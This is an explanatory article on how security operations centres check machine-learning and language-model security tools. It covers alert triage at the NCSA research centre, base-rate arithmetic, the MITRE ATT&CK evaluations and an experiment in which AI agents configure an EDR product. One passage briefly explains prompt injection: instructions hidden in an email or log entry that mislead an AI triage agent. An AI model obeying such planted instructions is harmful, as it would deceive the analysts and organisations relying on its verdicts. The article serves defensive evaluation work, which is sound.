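# How people check AI security tools: telling real threats from false alarms and malfunctions

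## How AI security tools raise alerts and how people check them

An AI security tool is a program that uses machine learning to look for signs of attack in computer activity, email or program code. Research on automatic intrusion detection goes back to about 1980, long before the language models that some of these tools now contain. Detection has been difficult throughout that time because attacks are rare and a lot of harmless activity resembles them. The tools produce alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts are caused by harmless activity or failed attacks. Some attacks set off no alert, and sometimes the tool itself breaks. People therefore check the tools' output, and in larger organisations this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems, reviews alerts and responds to attacks.

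### The path of an alert

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. The server ran the database program Postgres and accepted connections from the internet, and one of its user accounts had no password. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues use the centre's alert logs and incident report to reconstruct what happened next.

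Detection starts with the logs that computers keep of logins, program starts and errors, and with records from sensors. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, for instance, runs on individual computers and servers, where it records activity, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate the machine. Network sensors record which machines exchange traffic. The Illinois centre used Zeek, an open-source network monitor, with its own rules. The attacker's login raised no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the captured server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds, as a computer does when someone uses it to scan for further victims.

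Alerts and logs then go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), software that collects them from many sources in one place for analysts. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also compares the records with a baseline of normal activity and looks for connections between them. This lets it raise its own alerts, for example when someone logs in from an unfamiliar place and then downloads a large amount of data.

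Software usually filters out some alerts before an analyst sees the queue. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe this filtering as a choice between "pass" and "suppress" for each alert, made without changing the detection rules. Some centres also let software act on alerts. Since 2020 the Illinois centre has run a router that automatically blocks addresses behind certain alerts. On the morning of the break-in, it stopped the attacker's scans of at least 35 machines inside the centre, but a person had to handle the alerts about the captured server.

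First-tier analysts triage alerts by closing them, investigating them, or passing them to a more senior colleague. By 07:11 the incident had produced 1,101 alerts, nearly all about the one server. The average was 0.14 per machine in a four-hour window. At that point an analyst recognised what was happening and cut the server off. Containment often has to come before the full investigation, as it did here. About an hour later an outside service confirmed that one of the files the attacker had downloaded was malicious. The team spent the day extracting the attacker's addresses from the logs, and at about six in the evening it closed outside access to Postgres on certain servers.

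The review took much longer to begin. The centre did not have a copy of the server for forensic study until 23 December. Yang and colleagues searched the connection logs for the whole year and found that the same attacker had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines on five separate days about a month before the break-in. Each scan had raised an alert, but the centre received tens of thousands of alerts a day, and five about scanning had given nobody a reason to look.

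### Rules, anomaly detectors, classifiers and agents

The scan alert came from a rule, also called a signature, which is a fixed description of suspicious activity that a person writes in advance. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), notes that signatures handle known attacks quickly but have trouble with unknown ones. The person writing a rule also has to decide how general to make it, because a broader rule catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules built on generalised characteristics significantly increased analysts' workload, as did rules that did not separate successful attacks from failed ones.

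An anomaly detector builds a statistical model of normal behaviour for a user, machine or network and flags departures from it. Because it doesn't rely on descriptions of known attacks, it can in principle catch a new attack, or an employee who misuses a legitimate account. Its weakness is that attackers can distort the model. If an intruder is already inside while the detector is learning, the detector learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal, and a patient attacker can shift the model gradually.

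A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as past emails marked malicious or harmless. It also learns any labelling mistakes in those examples. It computes a score for each new item and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It receives an alert as text, queries the SIEM or other tools, adds the results to its working text, and repeats this until it writes a verdict or, if the operator allows it, takes an action. It can handle material without a fixed format. However, it can also make false statements, and an attacker can hide instructions to the model in an email or log entry, which is called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues want evaluations to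 report both weaknesses.

A rule may raise an alert, a classifier may rank it, and an agent may then gather the background. The person reviewing the alert then has several machine judgements to check, some harder than others. Anyone with the training can read a rule and see why it fired. A learned model's score usually comes with much less information about how the model reached it, and an agent's written explanation may read well and still be wrong.

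### What an alert can turn out to be

The Illinois break-in was a true attack, meaning one that succeeded in compromising or damaging a system. If the same attacker had guessed passwords all night and never got in, the alerts would have been about an attack attempt, which is hostile activity that fails to achieve its goal. An attempt rarely needs an urgent response, but the five early scans suggest that it can be worth remembering.

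Many other alerts have no attacker behind them. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who separated these alerts into two kinds. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its rule but has a legitimate explanation. One interviewee gave the example of a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The alerts are correct, but many companies keep the old versions because other systems depend on them. A false alarm is an alert with no security event behind it. The same interviewee had a customer who sold furniture, including some kind of fold-down table. Each sale put the words "drop table" into the network traffic and set off an alarm for a database attack, because the same words are a command that deletes part of a database. The team could not switch the rule off, because real attacks use those words.

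"False positive" covers both false alarms and benign triggers, although Yang and colleagues use it only for false alarms. A better rule would fix the furniture seller's problem, but dealing with benign triggers requires knowledge of the organisation, which can be hard to get. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network messages that the networking team at the next desks could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling anyone in the SOC. The "99%" in the study's title comes from an analyst's estimate of the share of false positives. The interviews suggest that most of these were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of the tools' accuracy.

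The categories also matter for training machine learning systems. Yang and colleagues point out that a system trained to find true attacks will learn badly if its data labels failed attempts and benign triggers the same way as successful break-ins. They know of no public benchmark that models the difference.

A missed attack, or false negative, occurs when the tool raises no alert or when somebody dismisses the alert. The login to the Illinois server is an example of the first case. The second happened at the American retailer Target in 2013, when its new detection software flagged the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. The company's security team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

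A malfunction is a failure of the tool itself, as opposed to a wrong judgement about an event, and it can go unnoticed. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a failed search in a SIEM often returns no report, and staff can mistake this for a search that found nothing. A server that stops sending logs can cause the same confusion. One SOC manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team calls customers to ask whether they have changed a server that has "gone quiet". The customers often do not know, so they go and check.

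### The base-rate problem

Arithmetic partly explains why so many alerts lead nowhere. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied a well-known result in probability to security tools, and he expanded the argument in a 2000 journal article. The argument uses four quantities. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious events that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision, which is what an analyst experiences, is the share of flagged events that are malicious.

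An organisation might have 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a tool that flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The tool catches 99 of 100 attacks. It also produces 10,098 alerts, so its precision is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%. If each alert took five minutes to check, a day's alerts would fill about 840 working hours. The cause is the size of the harmless group, since 1% of nearly a million is a hundred times larger than 99% of a hundred. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

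precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

For half of the alerts to be real, the tool can flag only 99 harmless events, the same as the number of malicious events it catches. Ninety-nine out of 999,900 harmless events is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the original 1%. Better recall hardly helps, because a tool that caught all 100 attacks at the original false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%.

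Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A positive result means a 1% chance of illness, but people tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate. For his security example, he imagined a small site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000, even lower than in the medical example. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if recall is perfect and 58% if recall is a more realistic 70%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alerts a day, which one person might manage to read. But only about 2% of alerts would be real, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

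That last step is a claim about people, and in 2000 nobody had tested it in computer security. Axelsson relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most of them stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He acknowledged that his frequencies were also assumptions, and the result depends on what counts as one event. He then compared published test results for 1990s detectors with his requirement. Several produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. The best signature-based detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but they were tested on simulated traffic, which may have been easier to handle than real traffic.

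Those detectors are long obsolete, but the formula also applies to their successors. Ndichu and colleagues still list the base rate as a main cause of alert fatigue, where analysts who get too many alerts skim, delay or ignore them. At the Illinois centre, about one alert in 10,000 was part of a real attack.

The formula also shows why organisations check alerts in stages. In the worked example, the tool's filtering raises the base rate from 1 in 10,000 events to about 1 in 100 alerts. Suppose a second check, by a person or another program, has the same error rates as the tool and makes its mistakes independently. It would pass 98 of the 99 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless events. Precision would rise from 1% to about 50%, but the second check would also miss one more attack. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. If the reviewer is misled by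 the same evidence as the tool, or simply trusts its score, the second check adds much less.

### Where people can check a tool

Before an organisation buys a tool, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises a proof of concept, a small trial installation with a defined purpose and an evaluation that includes the views of the analysts who would use the product. Test results from elsewhere can mislead because precision depends on the base rate. The tool from the worked example would have a precision of 99% in a test with as many attacks as harmless events, but the same tool would have a precision of 1% at the organisation. Research papers offer limited help, since Ndichu and colleagues found evidence from real operations in only a small part of the 87 core studies they reviewed.

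The next opportunity to check the tool is a trial in which its verdicts have no effect. The tool runs on live data and records what it would have flagged or blocked, while analysts work as usual, ideally without seeing its output. The team then compares the two sets of decisions. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), a practitioner's blog post, describes a related practice in which customers bought products to block intrusions, were disappointed by the false positives, and ended up running them in "detect only mode". Such a trial measures false positives under real conditions without disrupting anyone, but it is much less useful for measuring missed attacks. The Illinois centre recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years, so a month's trial there would most likely have contained none, and the comparison would not reveal an attack that both the tool and the analysts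 missed.

Once the tool is in use, people can check each alert. Analysts ask whether the activity is still going on, what programs were running on the machine and whether somebody had a reason to do this, and they often rely on their knowledge of the organization to answer. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 agreed that automated systems cannot do detection and preliminary analysis without a human in the loop. The sample was small and not random, and only two practitioners used tools based on machine learning, so the result reflects attitudes from before language-model agents. The survey did not measure how well people check alerts.

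A separate check can come before the tool takes an action, such as isolating a server or disabling an account. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before the tool carries it out. With a human on the loop, the tool acts while a person watches and can intervene. Approval takes time, and the Illinois attacker had almost three and a half hours between the first alert and the block. But in the worked example, a tool that isolated the machine behind every alert without approval would disrupt about a hundred harmless activities for each attack it stopped. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could interrupt business, and Target had switched off a function that could have deleted the thieves' malware. A common compromise is to automate only where the evidence is strong and a mistake is easy to undo, as with the Illinois router, which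 blocks outside addresses that match high-confidence patterns. Approval also protects less when the approver accepts the tool's verdict without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

The remaining check is an audit, in which analysts reopen a sample of closed alerts to see whether the decisions were right. This requires that the logs still exist, and the Australian guidance suggests that organisations new to detection keep security logs for at least a year. Sampling works poorly for events that the tool never flagged. In the worked example, one missed attack lies among 989,902 unflagged events, and an auditor who drew 1,000 of them at random would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Auditors therefore also stage attacks of their own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regular exercises with well-known methods, such as scanning from inside the network,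 and occasional tests with new ones. The team then checks whether the systems produced the expected logs, whether the logs reached the SIEM, and whether an alert followed. If the logs arrived but no alert followed, the detection missed the attack. If the logs never arrived, the team has found a malfunction that would have gone unnoticed on a quiet day.

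## The MITRE evaluations: testing products with simulated attacks and harmless activity

An organisation choosing a product can rarely stage a full attack against every candidate, but it can look at tests that others have run. The best known are the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They are based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of real attackers' tactics (their aims at a given stage, such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). In each yearly round, MITRE carries out an adversary emulation, in which people or software repeat the known methods of a real attacker group in a controlled setting. In 2024 it began adding harmless activity and counting how often products reacted to it, so the results now include some evidence about false positives.

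### From attacker group to published result

MITRE first chooses which attackers to imitate. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's analysts study threat reports, malware samples and alerts, then break a group's behaviour down into steps. A development team turns the steps into an emulation plan, a script for a complete attack on a mock company network, and writes its own versions of the group's tools. Other staff examine the traces the attack leaves and work out what a product should detect at each point.

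Vendors volunteer their products. MITRE places them in identical environments and runs the same attack against each, using Caldera, its own software for automating emulations. MITRE records whether the product detected each small step of the attack and how much detail the alert gave. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024), an account by a vendor that took part, gives the example of a program that steals passwords from a computer's memory. A "general" detection flags the program as suspicious and gives the basic facts of what ran, where and when. A "tactic" detection adds that the program was trying to steal passwords. A "technique" detection also names the method, here reading the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.

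Adding up all three kinds of detection gives an impressive total that hides these differences. *EDR und XDR*, a guide to the tests in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, says that administrators can immediately work with only tactic and technique detections. It also says that in the 2021 round one attack step could count as several detections, so a careless reader could calculate a detection rate above 100%.

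After the detection tests, vendors get a day to change their products. They may add detection rules, collect more data or alter what the analyst sees, and MITRE then repeats steps of the test. It marks any new success as a "configuration change". It marks an alert as "delayed" if a person had to help before the alert met the criteria.

The protection tests come last and use malicious activity that the vendors have not seen before. MITRE runs short sequences of techniques, called micro-emulations, because a product that blocked the first step of one long attack would leave the later steps untested. For each sequence, MITRE records whether the product blocked it and how far the attacker got. Vendors can skip these tests, and ESET, a regular participant, says about two-thirds opt in.

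MITRE publishes all the results, including the number and severity of the alerts, but does not rank the products. It tests each product as a whole, so the results do not separate the contribution of machine learning from that of ordinary rules.

### False positives in the 2024 and 2025 rounds

In the 2024 round, MITRE (2024) tested products from 19 vendors against two kinds of ransomware and against North Korean malware for Apple computers. According to Palo Alto Networks, the detection tests included 20 harmless actions and the protection tests included 30. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. He also described products that detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%.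 If that rate refers to the 20 harmless actions in the detection tests, such a product flagged 18 of them.

In earlier rounds, a product like this would have looked excellent. According to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, some vendors used to issue thousands of alerts in a single scenario. The results did not penalize them for it.

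The 90% figure is still a poor guide to how often the product would be wrong in daily use. MITRE's harmless actions included some that attackers also perform, such as running a script on an Apple computer, but most events on a company's network look nothing like an attack. A buyer therefore cannot use the figure in the precision formula from the previous section.

MITRE (2025) published the next round, with 11 vendors, on 10 December 2025. One scenario followed Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving up their logins and then moves into the company's cloud services. The other followed Mustang Panda, an espionage group backed by the Chinese state. This was MITRE's first round to test attacks inside cloud services and the first to test whether products detect reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about a target.

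Sophos, a participant in this round, reports in *Game of clones* (2025) that legitimate administrators in the Scattered Spider scenario ran several of the same commands as the attacker. The commands alone did not indicate an attack, but Sophos thought the attacker's use of them deserved investigation because the user had logged in remotely from an outside address and people rarely ran those commands on that machine.

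One of MITRE's seven planned protection tests consisted only of harmless activity, so products should have blocked nothing. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something. If about two-thirds of the 11 vendors took the protection tests, as ESET's figure suggests, then three of the seven or eight participants blocked harmless activity.

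MITRE had to drop another of the seven tests. It concerned the identity provider, the service that checks an employee's login and confirms their identity to other programs. In a trust relationship, one system accepts logins that another has confirmed. An attacker with administrator's rights can change these relationships to gain lasting access, but administrators also change them for legitimate reasons, such as a merger between two companies. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped the test because it is difficult to tell legitimate administration from malicious action. The difference is whether somebody authorised the change. A security product usually has no record of that, but an analyst can ask the administrator.

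The number of alerts also varied widely. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester warns that a low number doesn't necessarily mean a product missed attacks. Vendors increasingly combine related alerts into one case, and the console may hide many of the less serious alerts.

### How little a clean score proves

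A product that flags none of 20 harmless actions has done well, but 20 is a very small number for this purpose. Suppose that the product's true false-positive rate on such actions is *p*. The chance that it flags none of them in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

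When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the bounds without the approximation.

| Harmless actions, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

In the earlier example of an organisation with a million events a day, the tool needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half of its alerts to be real. Showing that a tool meets that rate takes about 30,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. A tool that raises no false alarms in only 20 trials could still have a rate 1,400 times as high, or about 139,000 false alerts a day at that organisation.

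The actual number is likely to be lower, because the harmless actions in the test are harder to tell from attacks than ordinary events are. The bound also applies only to actions like those tested, and a real network has many kinds that MITRE never tried. A false positive is more informative than a clean score. If a product's true false-positive rate on these actions were 1 in 10,000, it would have only a 0.2% chance of flagging at least one of 20, so a single false positive is good evidence that the rate is well above that.

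The detection scores have a similar weakness because the 90 small attack steps in the 2025 round came from emulations of only two groups, and steps in the same attack are not independent trials. A product that detects all 90 steps may still miss another group's methods.

### Tuning, "100%" claims and missing vendors

IT-Administrator compares the evaluations to an open-book exam, because MITRE names the attacker group months in advance, the techniques are in a public catalogue, and vendors can configure their products for the occasion. The magazine quotes Brook Chelmo, a marketer at the security vendor Exabeam, on a "MITRE mode" of settings that nobody would use in normal operation. Lex Crumpton, the technical lead of the evaluations, answered this kind of criticism in a Dark Reading interview that MITRE has republished in part. She said that vendors receive a list of the techniques in scope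 but do not know which ones MITRE will choose. She also described the evaluations as a collaboration to improve products and defences, with less emphasis on grades.

Her answer solves only part of the problem, because a vendor can still prepare for everything on the list. The harmless activity is probably a better safeguard. A vendor that makes its product more sensitive for the test now risks a visible false-positive rate, although the test includes so few harmless actions that it will miss some oversensitive products.

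Vendors' advertising makes the results harder to use. Sophos announced that it had detected 100% of the attack in 2025, all 90 steps, and noted in a footnote that this was in the "configuration change" run. Its products also raised hundreds of alerts and blocked harmless activity in the protection tests. Cynet claims that in 2024 it was the only vendor with full protection and full detection, with no false positives and no configuration changes, yet its product also blocked harmless activity in 2025. Both results can be true, because even a product with no false positives on the 50 harmless actions of 2024 could have an underlying false-positive rate of almost 6%, and both the test and the product may have changed by 2025.

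Forrester thinks a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the favourable results, used settings that are unrealistic outside the test, or treated the exercise as a competition. It adds that a perfect score would not be desirable. Both thieves and employees pack up files and send them out of the company, so a product that blocked this every time would be a nuisance. ESET, which had a detection score of 66.67%, says its engineers deliberately do not pursue complete coverage. Its score gives it an interest in saying so, but its position agrees with Forrester's argument.

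The number of vendors taking part has also fallen, from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks took part in 2024 but not in 2025, and all three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Buyers therefore have no 2025 results for these vendors. Vendors who expect to do badly may also be more likely to stay away, which would make the industry look better in the published scores than it is. There is no direct evidence that these three stayed away for that reason, and Palo Alto Networks had boasted of its earlier results.

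Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports harsher explanations. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily on publicity without improving security. CrowdStrike was absent in 2024 but took part in 2025. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that participation takes a lot of vendors' time and staff. He said that MITRE makes each round harder than the last and does not always get the balance right. A yearly forum where vendors helped set the objectives had also lapsed, and he promised to revive it for 2026. Clancy warned against comparing results across years because each round emulates different attackers.

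MITRE published each of its last two rounds in December, and the 2026 enterprise results do not seem to be out yet. Palo Alto Networks has joined a rival programme called PIVOT, along with CrowdStrike, Sophos and others. SE Labs, a British testing company, runs it and expects to publish in January 2027. Its testers follow each attack to the end, so buyers can see whether a product stopped the intruder early or only raised an alert while the intruder carried on. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, also includes harmless administrative work in its EDR test. It certified nine products in May 2026 but does not name those that failed, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never entered.

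### How organisations test their own tools

Even a perfect public test would use somebody else's network, so organisations simulate attacks on their own. One way is purple teaming, a joint exercise between attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team). The attackers say which technique they are about to use and carry it out. The defenders trace it from log to alert, as in the audits described earlier. They fix any gap, for example with a new rule, and the attackers try again. Rerunning an attack after a configuration change makes a product comparison harder to interpret, but the purpose of purple teaming is to find and fix gaps.

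Organisations can reuse a simulated attack from the evaluations instead of inventing their own. MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2025), the public emulation plan from the 2025 round, includes step-by-step instructions and source code that others may reuse if they have explicit authorisation. Defenders can also copy the harmless part of the evaluations by asking an administrator to do ordinary work that resembles the attack, such as listing the machines on the network, and seeing what the tool does.

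Purple teaming takes skilled people's time, so most organisations cannot do it every week. Automated attack simulation repeats a library of attack techniques on the live network without a person directing each one. An organisation can run it after every update and notice when a detection has stopped working.

Picus Labs, part of a company that sells attack simulations, analysed more than 338 million of them from the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that defences blocked 69% of the simulated actions on average, up from 62%. In separate tests that began with an attacker already inside the network, they blocked only 37%. Defences blocked Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, 94% of the time when it read passwords from the usual place in memory, 17% when it read them from elsewhere in memory, and 3% when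 it took them from the Windows registry, a database of settings. An organisation that had tested only the usual method would have overestimated its protection against the tool.

These numbers come from a seller's own customers, and the averages depend on which actions the simulation includes. A low blocking rate is also not always a failure. Defences stopped only about 10% of the reconnaissance inside networks, but administrators run similar queries, and blocking all of them would disrupt their work. For such actions, recording them and raising an alert when the context is unusual matters more than blocking them. A simulation can measure false positives only if somebody adds harmless activity to it.

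Replayed logs can fill that gap. The team stores logs from ordinary weeks and from past incidents, feeds them to a tool or to a new version of its rules, and examines the resulting alerts. The organisation in the example would collect enough events, 30,000, in about 43 minutes, but it would need to spread the sample over weeks because events from the same hour resemble one another. Analysts would only have to read the events that the tool flags, since only those can be false positives. If they find no false positives, they have evidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, which a public test with 20 or 30 harmless actions cannot provide.

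Replay also has limits. The logs contain only what the organisation collected at the time, and replaying them cannot test whether a tool would block an attack. Many EDR products react to programs as they run and do not accept old records, so a log-only trial on live machines is a better check for them. For its own blocking rules, Microsoft recommends running such a trial for 30 days and adding exceptions for business software before turning on blocking.

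### AI agents and a commercial EDR product

People have begun to use AI agents to choose these rules. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes a test in which agents configure Microsoft Defender XDR, a security suite that includes EDR, while an automated attacker tries to get past it. The test ran on a laboratory network of eight machines, and the attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program that breaks into networks to find their weaknesses. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero. The paper is a preprint and covers one laboratory, one attacker and one security product.

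Each trial began with NodeZero attacking the network before the agent had changed anything. The agent then received the records of the attack and chose from a list of 26 rules and settings, most of which it could switch off, set to log only or set to block. The test limited the changes in each round to reflect the work of introducing them carefully in a real company. A program checked that the choices stayed within the limit and that the settings existed, then the system applied them and NodeZero attacked again. One agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, and the other used Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller security model from Cisco. In six of eight trials the agents arrived at the same three settings, though in one of those trials two of the settings only logged. The test therefore provides little evidence about which model is better, and Prinos and Brush emphasize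 three lessons about measurement.

Their first lesson is that Microsoft designed the product's records for analysts, not for experiments. A rule against password theft fired 55 times during the trials, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal passwords. Most of the 55 events came from ordinary Windows processes, and the paper states in one place that all of them were harmless, so these totals don't show that the rule caught 15% of the attempts. Another rule, against running commands remotely, fired 47 times against 66 attempts, mostly on the attacker's activity. The true number may be higher, because the product reports repeated events from the same process only once an hour. Counting blocks would therefore have made the first rule look better than it was and may have made the second look worse. Prinos and Brush recommend checking which process set off each rule and comparing the product's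 records with the attacker's own. The attacker's records contained 15 actions that the defences had apparently stopped, and two of these were missing from the product's records.

The second lesson is to work out which part of the product made each block. Microsoft's product has an automatic response function that can restrict a user account without human approval, and the agents had no control over it. Across the 16 attacks that followed a configuration, this function accounted for 4,707 of the 4,758 recorded blocks, and the rules the agents had chosen accounted for the other 51. Someone who saw only the total might have credited the agents with a strong defence. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because the product records every automatic block but limits how often it reports the rules' events.

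Third, the automatic function behaved differently from day to day. With the same settings, it blocked 111 actions in a test on 18 May and 991 in a test two days later. It also restricted essentially only the user account through which NodeZero had first got in, leaving the attacker's other accounts unrestricted. A different starting account might have given different results.

Some of the trouble came from the researchers' own earlier attacks, which left alerts that raised the machines' risk scores. In early trials the product responded by isolating machines and stopping NodeZero almost immediately, so several consecutive tests produced almost no data. From the third pair of trials on, Prinos and Brush closed old alerts and reset the risk scores between runs, and the number of automatic blocks at the start of a trial fell sharply. When organisations regularly simulate attacks on their own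 networks, a product may likewise stop one attack mainly because of alerts left by an earlier one.

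## What four years of alerts at one research centre turned out to be

To learn what fills an analyst's queue on an ordinary day, researchers have to find out what caused a real organisation's alerts, because simulated attacks only show how a product reacts to planned activity. Organisations rarely allow such research, but the National Center for Supercomputing Applications did. Yang and colleagues analysed 115,617,526 alerts that the centre's network monitor, Zeek, raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had the security team's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which happened during the period the alerts cover.

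The centre has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Its monitor raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and, after a gap in the records, just under 25,000 a day from December 2020. The study's range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day refers to these two averages, so single days could be quieter or much busier. Alerts may have fallen because the centre improved its rules and, in 2020, began to block some addresses automatically. The earlier average may also have been high because a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) scanned the centre heavily in 2018. The study does not separate these effects.

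### How the researchers sorted the alerts

Yang and colleagues looked for causes only in the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, because they needed the automatic blocks to identify attack attempts.

| Category | Alerts | Share | Basis for the label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | Incident reports |
| Attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | Automatic blocks, minus known benign triggers |
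| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | Rules and lists made with two of the centre's analysts |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | Everything left over |

To count the alerts from true attacks, the researchers took the addresses of the attackers and the compromised machines from the incident reports and searched for alerts about them on the same day. Only three attacks fell in this part of the period, and the Postgres break-in of November 2021 set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The figure of 0.01% therefore depends mostly on how many alerts one intruder set off. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts in total, which is less than one in a million.

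The researchers counted an alert as an attack attempt if the centre's router had blocked an address and they could not trace the alert to harmless activity. About 97% of these attempts were scans, and another 1.5% involved password guessing. The researchers call 27% a minimum, because attempts that the router did not block would be among the unknown alerts. But the figure may include harmless scanners that nobody recognised. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router and had not documented.

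Benign triggers took the most work to identify. The researchers and two analysts went through every type of alert and listed the machines and projects that had a good reason to set it off. When the records were unclear, they asked administrators and users, and they counted only clear cases as benign. The largest group, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms testing the centre's defences with its agreement. Another 1.4 million concerned outside domain names that pointed to machines inside the centre, which can be a sign of a compromised machine. These alerts were benign because the centre hosts websites for joint projects with other organisations.

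A further 2.6 million alerts were notices that the monitor had failed to log something. The study counts these as benign triggers because no attack was involved, although they are closer to signs of a malfunction. Without them and the notices about new network addresses, the share of benign triggers falls from 49% to about 30%. The share also depends on one unusual event in early 2022. About 92% of the outside testers' alerts concerned a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and these made up about one in six of all alerts in the 19 months.

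The table has no row for false alarms. Any false alarms are probably among the unknown alerts, together with attempts and benign triggers that the team didn't recognise, and perhaps attacks that it missed. The researchers looked more closely at 384 internal machines that had set off scanning alerts for no known reason. Some were running web crawlers, and others were legitimate scanners that another department had set up without properly informing the security team.

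Even so, if the table's other labels are right, false alarms made up at most 24% of the alerts. Benign triggers outnumbered them by at least two to one, or by at least 30% to 24% on the narrower count of benign triggers. If the logging notices count as benign triggers, false positives of both kinds made up between 49% and 73% of the alerts.

### Blocking without human review

The centre's router blocks addresses automatically. This handled 44.9% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day. If all nine members of the team had spent eight hours every day just reading those alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each one.

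About 2.5 million of the 6.5 million alerts handled by the blocking system were benign triggers, so by the study's own labels its precision was only about 61%. Many of these came from the outside testers, and temporarily blocking a tester's address probably does little harm. The study does not report whether any blocks interrupted legitimate users' work. Shutting down internal servers with the same precision would cause far more trouble.

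It is also hard to tell how well the blocks worked. Attackers used about three quarters of their addresses for attempts on only one day. The blocks may be the reason, but attackers also change addresses often.

### What the defenders saw during the Postgres break-in

The evening before the break-in, the attacker failed to get into several other servers. The attacker began scanning the centre's machines at 03:37 and broke into a server at 03:42. The first alert came at 03:44 and showed only that this server was scanning outside machines, which can also happen when a researcher runs a crawler.

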